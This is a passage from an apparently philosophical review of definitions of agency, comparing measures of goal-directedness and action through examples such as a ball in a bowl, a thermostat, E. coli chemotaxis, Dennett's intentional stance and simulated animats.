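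We could lower the ball's score by changing what we compare it with. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* includes a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the system doesn't act or takes some standard action. If the ball's default includes gravity, the ball was certain to reach the lowest place anyway, so it scores log₂ 1 = 0 bits. That seems right, but we get it only by assuming that a ball rolling downhill isn't doing anything, which is part of what we wanted to use the measure to find out.

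Yudkowsky also mentions that we could rate an action or plan instead of an outcome, by the fraction of available plans whose expected results are at least as good. A chess program that finds the best of 32 legal moves scores log₂ 32 = 5 bits, even if it later loses the game. To rate the ball this way, we would have to say which plans are available to it.

### Action in a world with fixed rules

Biehl and Polani (2017), in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, define action for worlds whose rules fix everything that happens, where it may seem that nothing ever has more than one action available. These include systems such as Conway's Game of Life, in which some patterns of cells, called gliders, travel across the grid. A glider can't make anything happen beyond what the rules determine, so Biehl and Polani look at what else could have happened in the same surroundings.

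On their definition, a pattern performs an action at time *t* if some other history that the rules allow contains a pattern such that:

- it occupies the same cells at *t* as the actual pattern;
- everything outside those cells is the same at *t* as it actually was;
- the two patterns differ at the next step.

The thermostat that switches on below 19°C and off above 21°C illustrates this, if we count the heater as part of it. At 20°C, the heating may be on or off, depending on which limit the room last crossed, and it will stay that way for the next minute. If we describe the surroundings only by temperature, they are the same in both cases, so the thermostat is acting in both. A thermostat that switches at exactly 20°C is not acting, because the temperature alone determines what it does next.

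Let *M* be the state of the entity and *E* the state of its surroundings. Biehl and Polani show that when an agent and its environment occupy fixed sets of variables, there are actions at *t* exactly when

*H*(*M*ₜ₊₁ | *E*ₜ) > 0.

The surroundings don't determine what the entity will do next, just as the hillside didn't determine where the deer would go. The thermostat at 20°C has two possible next states, so its entropy here is at most 1 bit. No observer in the surroundings can remove this uncertainty, because the observer's own state is part of those surroundings and is the same whichever entity is there.

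This kind of selection doesn't require free will. If the rules are deterministic, the two patterns can differ at the next step only because they already differ inside at *t*. The definition compares what differently arranged entities would do in the same surroundings, so it requires only that the outcome depend on something in the entity as well as on its surroundings. It doesn't imply that either entity could have done otherwise with the same past and the same laws.

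Biehl and Polani don't require actions to have a purpose. They acknowledge that purely random events count as actions unless the definition of an entity or a separate account of goals rules them out. The ball in the bowl also performs an action if we count its speed and direction as part of its state. When it crosses the lowest point from the left, it is in the same place and the same surroundings as a ball crossing from the right, but a moment later the two are in different places.

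In another way, the definition is too strict. Suppose a woman tells a friend that she will vote yes, and in every possible history in which the friend remembers this, she does vote yes. The friend's memory is part of the woman's surroundings, so her surroundings settle how she votes. If we describe her only by her vote, the definition implies that she doesn't act when she casts it. But telling someone what you are about to do can't stop you from doing it.

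Biehl and Polani (2015), in *Apparent actions and apparent goal-directedness*, had earlier asked when a system merely seems to act. They imagine a passive observer who receives a series of observations and has a memory of her own. If she is twice in the same state of memory with the same observation in front of her, and different things follow, she suspects a hidden mechanism. They call this an apparent action and measure its extent by

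*H*(*S*′ | *S*, *M*),

where *S* is what she observes now, *S*′ is what she observes next, and *M* is now the observer's memory. Suppose she watches a thief trying to open a safe and doesn't remember his earlier attempts. If the dial is at zero before each attempt, and four different combinations follow equally often, her uncertainty at those moments is log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

A ball flying through the air shows no apparent actions to an observer who remembers where it was a moment ago, because she can work out its speed and direction from the two positions and predict the rest of its path. An observer who saw only its present position would be less sure where it would go next, so the same ball could seem to act. A speck of dust jostled by molecules does show apparent actions, since even an observer who remembers its last position can't tell where it will go next.

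To exclude the speck, Biehl and Polani add a measure of apparent goal-directedness. They measure it by how much a standard program can compress the record of what the observer saw. The speck's random path hardly compresses. The ball's path compresses well, but the ball shows no apparent actions. The thief passes both tests because he keeps surprising the observer but never tries the same combination twice. A weathervane would also pass both if the observer couldn't feel the wind, because it turns unpredictably but points west so often that its record compresses. This result is consistent with Biehl and Polani's aim, which is to describe only appearances.

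### If actions had different effects

Kenton and colleagues define agents by the test already mentioned, whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. They use the example of a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe to show why it isn't enough to look at what a system achieves. The rock can block the pipe as well as any engineered plug, but it would not adjust if the pipe were wider. A shop that sets its prices to make a profit would adjust them if it knew that its customers had begun to care more about price.

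They work through the case of a mouse in the middle of three squares. There is cheese in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it aims right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it aims left, with probability 0.30. Now suppose we change the ice so that the mouse slips the wrong way three times out of four. It then does better to aim left, with the same probability of 0.70. If it learns this over repeated trials and starts aiming left, its behaviour depends on what its actions do, which is what the test looks for.

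Further experiments can show which outcome matters to the mouse. Suppose the mouse gets cheese equally often wherever it ends up. If it then stops adapting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues give an algorithm that uses such experiments to find decisions and goals in a causal model, and they prove it correct under certain assumptions. One is that every agent chooses the best available policy, which real mice don't always do. The experimenter's choice of variables can also change what the algorithm counts as a decision.

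The ball fails this test despite its 10 bits. It would roll to the bottom of the bowl just the same whether its arrival there rang a bell, opened a door or crushed the ball.

Suppose someone rewires a thermostat's heater so that it cools the room instead of warming it. When the room is at 18°C, the thermostat switches the heater on and the room gets colder. Because the room is still below 20°C, the thermostat leaves the heater on, and the room goes on cooling indefinitely. To keep the room near 20°C, the thermostat would have to reverse its rule and switch the heater on only when the room was too warm. It doesn't, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is not an agent.

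But if the designers had known that the device would cool the room, they would presumably have built the thermostat to work the other way round. The thermostat together with the process that created it does adapt to what its actions do, so the two together count as an agent on their definition. They say the same of most programs trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from rewards. A trained program usually keeps the same policy even if its actions start to have different effects, but training would have produced a different policy if they had had those effects from the start. They think simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to whatever created them.

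This explains well why a thermostat seems to have a goal even though it would get the temperature wrong in a rewired house. The definition is harder to apply to the chess program. If we change how knights move, the program will play badly until we edit the code that describes their moves. It will then search as before and find good moves under the new rules. We could say that we informed the program of the change, as we would inform a human player, and that it adapted. Or we could say that we built a slightly different program. Kenton and colleagues require that an agent be able to become aware of the change, and it isn't clear what that would mean for the chess program.

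### How well a goal predicts behaviour

Kenton and colleagues' test determines only whether a system is an agent. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure that comes in degrees. This measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better we can predict a system's behavior by supposing that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

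A goal doesn't by itself imply any particular behaviour, because a system may pursue it well or badly. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success the system could have. For each level, they take the most random behaviour that would achieve it, so as not to assume anything else about the system. Then they pick whichever of these models best predicts what the system actually does. If *π* is a model of this kind, and the system has *k* options in situation *s* and takes option *d*, its score for a single decision is

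max over *π* of the average of [ln *π*(*d* | *s*) − ln(1/*k*)].

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or its right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model assigns probability 0.8 to going towards the cheese, so its average log-probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50. A random guess gives ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69, so the mouse scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score the maximum of 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0.

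MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for any goal that its decisions can't affect. A weathervane tracks the wind closely, but it scores zero for any goal about the wind's direction because it can't change that direction. They also prove that multiplying all the values in a goal by the same number doesn't change the score. If cheese is worth twice as much to the mouse, its score is still 0.19. But the maximum score rises with the size of the problem. A mouse that makes ten such choices in a row can score up to 6.9. The higher score reflects more chances to see evidence of the mouse's goal and doesn't mean that it is ten times as much of an agent.

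The thermostat shows how this measure differs from Kenton and colleagues' test. Suppose a room is too cold half the time and too warm the other half, and the thermostat switches the heating on when it is too cold and off when it is too warm. We can predict this behavior perfectly from the goal of a comfortable room, so the thermostat scores 0.69. If we rewire the heater to cool, the thermostat makes the worse choice every time but still scores 0.69, because a system that reliably does the worst thing for a goal is as predictable from that goal as one that reliably does the best. MacDermott and colleagues note this and say that such systems could be given a negative score instead.

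The ball also scores well. If we treat its resting place as a decision among 1,024 options and its goal as being low down, it scores ln 1,024 ≈ 6.93 nats, or 10 bits, which equals its optimisation power. To exclude the ball, we would have to deny that its resting place is a decision. We can't use the measure to show this, because we have to choose what to treat as a decision before we can calculate a score.

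Often we don't know what goal a system might have. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a program that recommends content and may be trying to change what its users like in some unknown direction. They extend the measure to such cases by trying a set of possible goals and keeping the one that best predicts the system's behavior. This makes the measure more useful but also easier to satisfy. A set of every possible goal would include one that fits a coin that always lands heads.

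### How a bacterium finds food

The bacterium *E. coli* has no nervous system, but it can find its way towards food, a behaviour biologists call chemotaxis. It swims with several long filaments called flagella, each turned by a motor in the cell's surface.

1. Receptors on the cell's surface bind food molecules, such as certain sugars and amino acids. The more food there is, the more receptors are occupied.
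2. Empty receptors keep an enzyme called CheA active, and occupied ones make it less active. CheA attaches phosphate to a small protein called CheY.
3. CheY with phosphate attached drifts to the motors and makes them more likely to turn clockwise.
4. While the motors turn anticlockwise, the flagella form a bundle that pushes the cell forward, typically for about a second. When one or more motors turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart. The cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second and then sets off in a largely random new direction.
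5. Other enzymes add small chemical marks, called methyl groups, to the receptors or remove them. Over several seconds this returns CheA to its usual level of activity, whatever the amount of food. These are the marks that serve as the cell's memory.

When the cell swims towards more food, the number of occupied receptors rises faster than the marks can compensate. CheA becomes less active, less CheY carries phosphate, and the cell tumbles less often. When it swims away from food, it soon returns to tumbling at its usual rate or slightly above it.

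The bacterium picks directions more or less at random, but swims for longer in those that lead towards food. Suppose it can only swim directly towards the food or directly away, at 20 micrometres a second, and its runs last 2 seconds when it is approaching and 1 second when it is moving away. On average, it gains 40 micrometres and loses 20 in every 3 seconds, so it gets about 7 micrometres closer each second, which is about three times its own length.

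The bacterium's behaviour counts as action under Biehl and Polani's definition because bacteria with different marks can behave differently in the same water. We can also predict its behaviour better than chance by assuming that its goal is to reach food, though far from perfectly because its new directions are so random.

The bacterium does less well on Kenton and colleagues' test. Suppose we could alter the flagella so that clockwise turning pushed the cell forward and anticlockwise turning made it tumble. The bacterium would then tumble when conditions were improving and swim on when they weren't, and nothing in the mechanism described above would reverse its rule. Mutation and natural selection might reverse the rule over many generations. The bacterium is therefore in much the same position as the thermostat, with natural selection in place of the designers. This suggests that the test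 requires more than minimal agency. It requires the ability to find out what one's actions do and change them accordingly. Mice and people have that ability, and so does an AI agent that reads an error message and tries a different command.

But the bacterium also differs from the ball, even if neither can learn. Gravity moves the ball, while the food doesn't pull on the bacterium, and a dead bacterium in the same water would drift. The food affects where the living one goes only because of how its receptors and motors work, and the cell supplies the energy for swimming.

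### Falling rocks and internal control

In *Agency as Internal Control*, the philosopher Gunnar Babcock and the biologist Daniel McShea argue that agency requires more than goal-directedness, which even a falling rock has a little of. They use the usual definition of goal-directedness, which has two conditions: persistence (recovering from disturbances) and plasticity (succeeding from different starting points). A rock falling down a well meets both to a small degree.

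Babcock and McShea think goal-directedness comes from a larger structure, which they call a field, that surrounds the thing it directs. For the rock, the field is gravity. For a dung beetle rolling its ball away from the dung pile, where other beetles might steal it, the field is polarised light in the sky. The beetle keeps a straight course over stones and through grass. When experimenters fitted beetles with shields that hid the sky, the beetles could no longer find their way from the pile. The beetle also needs its brain and muscles, but Babcock and McShea say only the light directs it. A plan stored entirely inside the beetle would fail as soon as something knocked the beetle off course.

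A field can direct something without intending to, and it can direct a lineage as well as an organism. On the Aldabra atoll, birds called rails have evolved flightlessness more than once. Babcock and McShea regard this as a goal-directed trend, with the island's ecology as the field. But they don't think the lineage is an agent, because the direction comes from outside it.

Babcock and McShea hold that a system has agency to the extent that the fields directing it are inside it. They compare two swimmers moving away from the shore. A rip current carries one out, however hard she swims against it, while the other swims out to get away from noisy children. Both move in a goal-directed way, but only the second directs herself, because her wants control the parts of her brain that control her muscles. *E. coli* also controls its flagella, so they count it as an agent to some degree, whereas a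 rock controls no part of itself. They think agency increases with the number and depth of such layers of control, and that determinism wouldn't undermine it.

This account draws the right distinction between the two swimmers and explains how a rock and a bacterium can have something in common without both being agents. How to apply the account is less clear when a system relies on both kinds of field. The beetle depends on the sky for its direction, and the second swimmer depends on the noise for hers. Babcock and McShea say that someone lacks agency to the extent that the fields guiding her are mainly external, but we need a way to tell which fields guide her most.

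Biehl and Polani's comparison may help here. The current would carry the first swimmer out to sea whatever she wanted. The noise sends the second swimmer away only because she wants quiet, and a swimmer who liked the company of children would have stayed. The second swimmer's surroundings therefore allow different movements, but the current does not. By this standard the beetle also directs itself, since a beetle that had just arrived to feed would not walk away from the pile under the same sky.

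It is also unclear what counts as being inside a system. One kind of fungus grows in the bodies of carpenter ants. An infected ant leaves its nest, climbs a plant and clamps its jaws onto a leaf or twig, where it dies and the fungus releases its spores. The fungus is inside the ant and helps control where it goes, but the climb serves the fungus, and it would be strange to say the fungus makes the ant more of an agent. Babcock and McShea can reply that they require the guiding field to be part of the organism, and the fungus isn't part of the ant. That seems right, but it means that finding that an ant's movements are controlled from inside its body doesn't settle whether the ant controls them.

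## Is agency a fact about the system or about its description?

Whether an infected ant controls its own climb depends partly on whether we count the fungus as part of the ant. Similarly, entropy depends on how we coarse-grain a system's states, and selectivity depends on what we count as an action. Agency may therefore be only a feature of some ways of describing the ant, rather than a property of the ant itself.

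### The intentional stance

We can predict what a chess computer will do in at least three ways, which Daniel Dennett calls stances in *Real Patterns* (1991). From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and the state of the circuits. From the design stance, we assume that the machine works as its makers intended. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent that wants to win and knows the rules. *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (2014) points out that we can switch between the stances without contradiction, since an opponent, a programmer and a repairman need different ones.

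*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) treats the intentional stance as an optional perspective, not an inherent property of the system. This doesn't have to mean that anything is an agent if we call it one, because Dennett thinks some patterns are really there to find. His example is a picture of 900 black and white dots. If the dots form five black bars with a few errors, we can reproduce the picture by describing the bars and listing the errors, instead of sending all 900 bits. Picking out one dot in 900 takes about 10 bits, so listing ten errors takes only about 100. A pattern is real, he says, if some description is shorter than the full list of dots, "whether or not anyone can concoct it", and pure noise has no such description.

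His main example is a chess player built inside Conway's Game of Life. It would need something like ten trillion cells. We could predict its next move by applying the rules to every cell through a few hundred thousand steps, or we could work out its best move. The second method is less reliable, because the program may play badly, but it is much easier. Similarly, if you throw a brick at someone, it is easy to predict that she will duck, but hopeless to trace every signal from her eyes to her muscles.

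*Dennett y el realismo fisicista* reports that Dennett told the philosopher Robert Nozick that an alien able to compute every local physical cause would still miss something real if it never took the intentional stance. The stance therefore does more than make up for our limited brains. The pattern it picks out is also more than something we agree to see. Dennett notes that astrologers see patterns everywhere too, but that nobody has got rich by betting on those patterns, only by selling them.

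More than one such pattern may fit the same person. Suppose Jones and Brown both predict Ella's actions from what they think she believes and wants. They usually agree, but tonight Jones expects her to order steak and Brown expects lobster. Each is sometimes wrong, and over the years both do equally well. Dennett thinks there may then be no further fact about whose account gives Ella's real beliefs.

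Engel (1995), in *Le patternalisme de Dennett*, objects that this notion of a pattern is too weak and indeterminate for Dennett's purpose. Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter test: a short program must be able to translate the system's physical states into the pattern. This would rule out reading a chess game into the vibrations of a stone. A program could pair each vibration with a move, but it would have to contain the whole game, so it would not be short.

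### Does an agent need another agent to observe it?

*What is an agent in reductionist materialism?*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, raises a problem for this approach. It accepts that a rock is an abstraction, a convenient summary of many particles. But if an agent is also an abstraction, it asks, "An abstraction for whom?" If the answer is "for an agent", the definition is circular.

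The circularity matters if we define an agent as whatever some agent can usefully treat as an agent. Defining a famous person as someone a famous person has heard of is circular in the same way. In a village where everyone has heard of everyone else, this definition fits whether all the villagers are famous or none are.

One reply in the discussion is that it is a factual question whether treating something as an agent helps us predict it. But this test still refers to us. A better reply uses Dennett's point that a pattern can exist before anyone finds it, and defines a system as an agent if a description in terms of goals and beliefs is shorter than the alternatives. This definition doesn't refer to an observer, so it applies to bacteria that lived billions of years before people existed. Another commenter similarly suggests asking how complex the simplest program would have to be to do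 a task equally well.

These replies need a standard for measuring length or complexity, and someone has to choose it, but that choice doesn't make the measurement circular. Similarly, every thermometer has a temperature, and we can still define temperature without first knowing the thermometer's.

A more radical reply in *What is an agent in reductionist materialism?* accepts that the reasoning agent is basic. Other agents are then programs that the reasoning agent believes the universe is running. The commenter expects different agents in the same universe to agree on which programs these are. But this doesn't explain the reasoning agent itself, so it falls short for a materialist who wants to explain all agents in terms of particles. Samengo meets a similar obstacle. She thinks a self with purposes is an observer's compressed description, and that this observer must be in the same brain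 as the self. She doesn't claim to know whether the two coincide, overlap or one contains the other.

### A mechanical observer

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, replace the human observer with a calculation. They compare two kinds of model of the same behaviour. A device model maps what the system has encountered directly to what it does next, while an agent model gives it a goal and predicts that it will usually take one of the best available steps towards it. If *D* is the average probability that the device models assign to the observed behaviour, *G* is the same for the agent models, and we begin with no preference between them, then by Bayes' rule

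*P*(agent | behaviour) = *G* / (*G* + *D*).

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device models choose each move based on the square in front and the previous move. Each agent model has the goal of reaching one of the balloons and makes mistakes at some rate. The table gives the surprisal of each path, −ln *p*, under both kinds of model. A lower number means a better explanation.

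| What the triangle does | Device models | Agent models |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon by a slow route | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The straight path favours an agent by e^6.85, or about 940 to 1. The slow route took 66 steps when 36 were enough, but the balloon was so hard to reach that an agent was still the better explanation. Random movement fits both models badly, and the triangle is rated 92% likely to be a device only because there is no third option.

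Whether the path with two balloons looks like an agent's depends on which models we include. The agent models score 30.3 if agents can change their goals. If each agent must keep one goal, they score 92.1, and the path looks like a device's. The test would also miss a triangle that wanted to reach the darkest corner, since no agent on the list has that goal.

Orseau and colleagues discuss a deeper problem with allowing every possible program as a device. One such program works out what an agent with a given goal would do and then does it, so describing an agent as a device takes only a fixed number of extra bits, however long we watch. They could penalize that program by counting running time as well. But the agent models' planning time isn't counted, so almost everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing the description of goals more heavily.

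One part of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, picks strong moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of that part is a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. But the short description predicts its moves only for someone who can already work out good moves.

### What people see in moving triangles

People are often careless about attributing agency. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed undergraduate women a film lasting about two and a half minutes. The film shows a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moving around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They asked 34 of the women to write down what happened. Only one described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she once called the large triangle "he". The others described living things, mostly people but in two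 cases birds, and 19 told a connected story. In a typical story, two men fight over a girl, who hides in a room and then escapes with the man she prefers.

Heider and Simmel asked another 36 women to interpret the shapes as people, and 35 of them called the large triangle aggressive, a bully or something similar. A third group of 44 saw the film backwards, and all but two described human actions, though their stories varied more. The first group provides the best evidence, because Heider and Simmel asked the other two groups what kind of *person* each shape was.

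The shapes in Heider and Simmel's film weren't even minimal agents. Heider and Simmel cut them out of cardboard and moved them slightly between exposures, much as Dretske's scientist moves the rat's paw. Yet, like their viewers, they described the film with words such as "fight" and "chase", because a purely geometrical account would have been too complicated. The chase is therefore a real pattern in Dennett's sense, although no triangle is chasing anything. A test that used only the movements on the screen could easily mistake the shapes for agents, as the viewers did.

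We tend to judge criteria for agency by intuition, rejecting a criterion if it counts a ball in a bowl as an agent or leaves out a fox. But if our intuitions respond to movements like chasing, a criterion that matches them may only measure how much something moves like an animal. *The Embodied Hijack* (Macrine, 2026) reviews an evolutionary explanation for our readiness to see agents. Mistaking the wind for a predator did our ancestors little harm, but failing to notice a real predator could kill them. Macrine adds that until recently only living bodies could hold a fluent conversation, so people may respond to a language model as they would to a living speaker even when they know it isn't one.

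We should rely on the intuitions that we still hold after learning how a thing works. Once viewers know that the triangle is cardboard, they have no reason to believe it was angry, even if it still looks angry. Many biologists know exactly how a bacterium turns its flagella and still say that it swims.

### Two creatures that do the same job

Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, argues that we have to look at a system's internal causes to identify agency, because we can't infer it from behaviour. Her animats are simulated creatures with brains of at most eight on-off elements: two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements. Blocks fall one at a time, drifting left or right, and an animat has to catch those of width 1 and avoid those of width 3. Fifty populations evolved separately for 60,000 generations, and 13 of them produced animats that never made a mistake.

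In some of the 13 brains, signals pass only one way, from the sensors towards the motors. In 6 of them, some elements also feed back to earlier ones. Albantakis compares one brain of each type. The two function very similarly and do the task equally well, but in the one with feedback, two hidden elements constrain each other.

Albantakis measures the difference with Φ, a number from integrated information theory. Φ is roughly how much information about a system's own past and future states we lose by cutting the system in two where the cut matters least. A one-way network has Φ = 0, since at least one part is unaffected by the rest. The two hidden elements with feedback have a Φ above zero, and she concludes that they form a single unit with a boundary that no observer has to choose, while the other brain is just "a cascade of switches". She doesn't claim that the integrated animat has goals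 of its own, which she thinks would take a far more complex structure.

Albantakis is right that behaviour isn't enough for agency, since Frankfurt's spider moves in the same pattern whether it moves itself or a boy pulls its strings. But this doesn't show that an agent's internal causes must form an integrated unit. When the one-way animat moves under a block, its own sensors and switches make it move, so it is a minimal agent. In the integrated animat, the unit includes only the two hidden elements, not the sensors or motors, so the unit isn't what catches the block.

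She also grants that a one-way network with enough elements and time could in principle do any task. If agency required integration, such a network could do everything a person does without being an agent. Someone who accepts integrated information theory may be content with that, but the theory is contested, and the experiment doesn't test it. The experiment does suggest that integration is useful, because the animats evolved more integrated brains when they had to catch blocks of widths 3 and 6 and avoid widths 4 and 5, a task that takes more memory.

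### When goals make a good explanation

Bourrat and Barron distinguish whether something is a candidate for having goals from whether explaining it in terms of goals is useful. To answer the first question, they imagine moving the thing to a random place in its normal environment and ask whether it could maintain itself and reproduce there. Most organisms could, as could a honeybee colony, which beekeepers routinely move. A heart could not, unless a surgeon reconnected it to a body.

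It is useful to say that the heart is for pumping blood. A step-by-step explanation of how it does this would fill a book, covering blood flow through elastic vessels, muscle chemistry and nerves. If we only want to know what the heart contributes to the body, one sentence is enough. Explaining something in terms of a goal can therefore be useful even when that thing is a poor candidate for having goals. This counts against defining an agent as whatever we can usefully describe in terms of goals.

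A short explanation can also leave out what matters. Biologists used to say that worker bees exist to serve the queen and raise her offspring, which hid the fact that workers collectively control the queen. In the 1960s, some claimed that animals behave in certain ways for the good of their species, and critics replied that this ignored what happens to individuals. Bourrat and Barron also warn against forgetting that "as if" was only shorthand.

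Bourrat and Barron's own test for candidates also depends on a choice about what to count as a thing's normal environment, which they admit is to some degree arbitrary. For example, retrotransposons are stretches of DNA that copy themselves to new places in the genome. Some can do this only if others in the cell supply the proteins they need, so they are candidates for having goals in a cell that contains those proteins but not in a cell that doesn't.

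### Four choices

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that every judgement about agency depends on choices of this kind. They begin with four conditions, taken largely from earlier work by Xabier Barandiaran and others. An agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to pursue that goal. They call the set of choices needed to apply these conditions a reference frame.

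We have to choose what to include inside the agent's boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, where we can count the stick as part of the person or part of the surroundings. With a learning program, we can draw the boundary around the whole neural network or only its last few layers, and this can change which policy is best for the "agent" inside. But such a choice may only settle which system we are talking about. If a woman weighs 60 kilograms, and 61 with her stick, that doesn't make weight relative to a frame. Abel and colleagues accept that the boundary may be a special case and say that their argument doesn't depend on it alone.

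To decide whether an action starts in a system, we have to choose which causes to consider. When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, the energy comes from the ball, whereas a bird's wingbeats start in the bird. To test less obvious cases, we need a causal model, and the verdict can change with the variables we include, as Kenton and colleagues say of their own test.

To attribute a goal to a system, we have to choose a principle for telling meaningful goals from trivial ones. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20°C behaves exactly as if that were its goal, and a rock behaves as if it wanted to convince everyone that it was a rock. Any behaviour is even optimal for a goal that gives every outcome a value of zero, because no action is then better than any other. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) likewise says that a system can generally be interpreted as an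 agent in many ways. We might prefer the simplest goal, or the one most useful for prediction, but we can't determine from the behaviour which principle to use.

For steering, we have to choose which changes count as adapting. A chess program that always plays the same move in the same position adapts if varying its moves with the position is enough, but not if it has to change the rule it uses to choose them.

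Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. This is the weakest part of their case, because having to choose doesn't show that every choice is equally good. With steering, we seem to be choosing between two meanings of "adapt". Whichever we choose, the program's moves vary and its rule doesn't. Goals are harder because experiments can rule out many of them, as changing the ice did for the mouse looking for cheese, but can't rule out the goal of doing exactly what one does in every situation. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of frames and a proof for later work.

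### Relative to a frame or relative to humans?

Even if Abel and colleagues are right, agency need not be relative to human beings. Velocity is also relative to a frame. A cup on a moving train has a velocity of zero relative to the train and perhaps 30 metres a second relative to the track, and neither is its true velocity. But the train and the track define these frames, so no observer is needed. Asteroids, for example, had velocities relative to the Sun long before there were people.

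People choose frames of reference to suit their purposes. Speed limits concern a car's speed relative to the road because that matters to drivers and pedestrians, but that speed doesn't depend on what they care about. Similarly, once Orseau and colleagues have fixed their lists of devices and goals and the weights given to them, the straight path favours an agent by about 940 to 1, whoever does the calculation.

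A frame can still presuppose humans. Suppose we call something an agent if an unaided person predicts it best by treating it as one. Agency would then depend on human abilities, and an alien with a better memory might find fewer agents than we do. This criterion is anthropocentric because it mentions people, not because it is relative to a frame.

The comparison with velocity has a limit. At ordinary speeds, we can add the cup's velocity relative to the train to the train's velocity relative to the track to get the cup's velocity relative to the track. People using different frames therefore never disagree about what will happen. Davidson thought rival interpretations of a person were related in the same way, like the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Dennett objected that Jones and Brown may make different predictions about Ella, and that no formula turns one account into the other. Nobody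 has yet given such a formula for frames of agency either, so agency may be relative without having a rule for converting between frames, as velocity does.

Some facts about motion, such as how fast two cars are approaching each other, are the same in every ordinary frame of reference. We could look for facts about agency that also stay the same across descriptions. *Contextual emergence of intentionality* reserves the term "true believers" for intentional systems that remain stable when the conditions of observation change. If a woman finds her usual bridge closed and walks home another way, she counts as an agent whether or not we include her stick in the system, and whether we follow her for a minute or a month. The thermostat's status as an agent is less secure, because on Kenton and colleagues' test it changes when we add the designers to the model.

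## Must an agent also have goals of its own?

Whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends on whether its designers are included in the analysis, because they gave it the goal of keeping a room near 20°C. Nobody gave a bacterium the goal of finding food. Many biologists and philosophers think this difference matters more than memory or selectivity, and that a system is an agent only if it has goals of its own.

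We need this further condition only if the three criteria, taken together, fail to separate agents from everything else.

### Applying the three criteria together

None of the works discussed so far combines internal state, entropy and selectivity into one test, so this table is only an experiment. The first column covers states that last and affect what the system does next. The second covers whether the system uses energy to keep itself ordered, since a bacterium in a glacier would fail a simple comparison of its entropy with that of the ice around it. To pass the third, a system must take only a few of the available actions, or produce only a few of the possible outcomes, and must behave differently in other circumstances.

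| Case | Internal state | Entropy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | No: its magnetic record doesn't affect what it does | No: it stays ordered without using energy | No: it rolls wherever the slope takes it |
| Gas | No: each arrangement of molecules vanishes almost at once | No: it spreads out as far as it can | No: it fills any container |
| Hurricane | Yes: its size and spin last for days and affect how it develops | Yes: heat from the sea keeps its winds organised | Doubtful: it changes course, but the surrounding winds largely steer it |
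| Thermostat | Barely: 1 bit, for the limit the room last crossed | No: it stays intact even when switched off | Yes: it brings a cold room to about 20°C and then stops heating |
| Bacterium | Yes: chemical marks record recent food levels | Yes: it uses food to rebuild its molecules | Yes: it swims for longer when it is heading towards food |
| Chess program | No: it keeps nothing between moves | No: people maintain the computer | Yes: it plays one of thirty or so legal moves |
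| Human being | Yes: memories can last for decades | Yes: food and oxygen keep the body going | Yes: someone with three job offers takes one |
| Company | Yes: its contracts and accounts affect what it does for years | Unclear: nobody has an agreed way to measure a company's entropy | Yes: it picks one price and changes it if demand falls |
| AI agent | Yes: its record of the task affects its next step | No: people power and repair its computers | Yes: it picks one command from many and tries another if that fails |

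The rock and the gas fail every test, while the bacterium and the human being pass them all. The other five cases are mixed, so the verdict depends on how many tests we require an agent to pass. If we require all three, the AI agent doesn't qualify. If two are enough, it does, but so does the hurricane. If one is enough, the chess program and the thermostat qualify too. The first criterion also sets no minimum amount of memory, so we could count the thermostat's 1 bit as a pass or a failure.

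The hurricane keeps itself going but hardly selects anything, and the AI agent does nothing to keep itself going, though it selects well. We can't work out which failure is worse by counting the criteria each one meets. Most people who think agents need goals of their own would probably say the AI agent's failure is worse, because they think such goals come from having to keep oneself going.

### Where norms might come from

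Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde set out an influential version of this view in *Defining Agency* (2009). Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023), in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, summarise its three conditions:

- Individuality: the system defines its own identity, so an observer doesn't have to decide where it begins and ends.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is the active source of its dealings with its surroundings.
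- Normativity: the system regulates this activity by norms, so it can succeed or fail.

A swimming bacterium seems to meet all three conditions. It builds its own membrane and supplies the energy for its motors. If it is starving and swims away from food, something has gone wrong. The conditions don't require thoughts or mental images, and don't mention humans.

The third condition is the hardest to explain, because physics tells us what a bacterium does and not what it ought to do. Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio, whose work Fulda discusses, find the norm in the bacterium's need to maintain itself. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

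1. A cell's parts keep breaking down, so the cell exists only as long as it replaces them.
2. Some activities, such as taking in food, are therefore necessary for the cell to go on existing.
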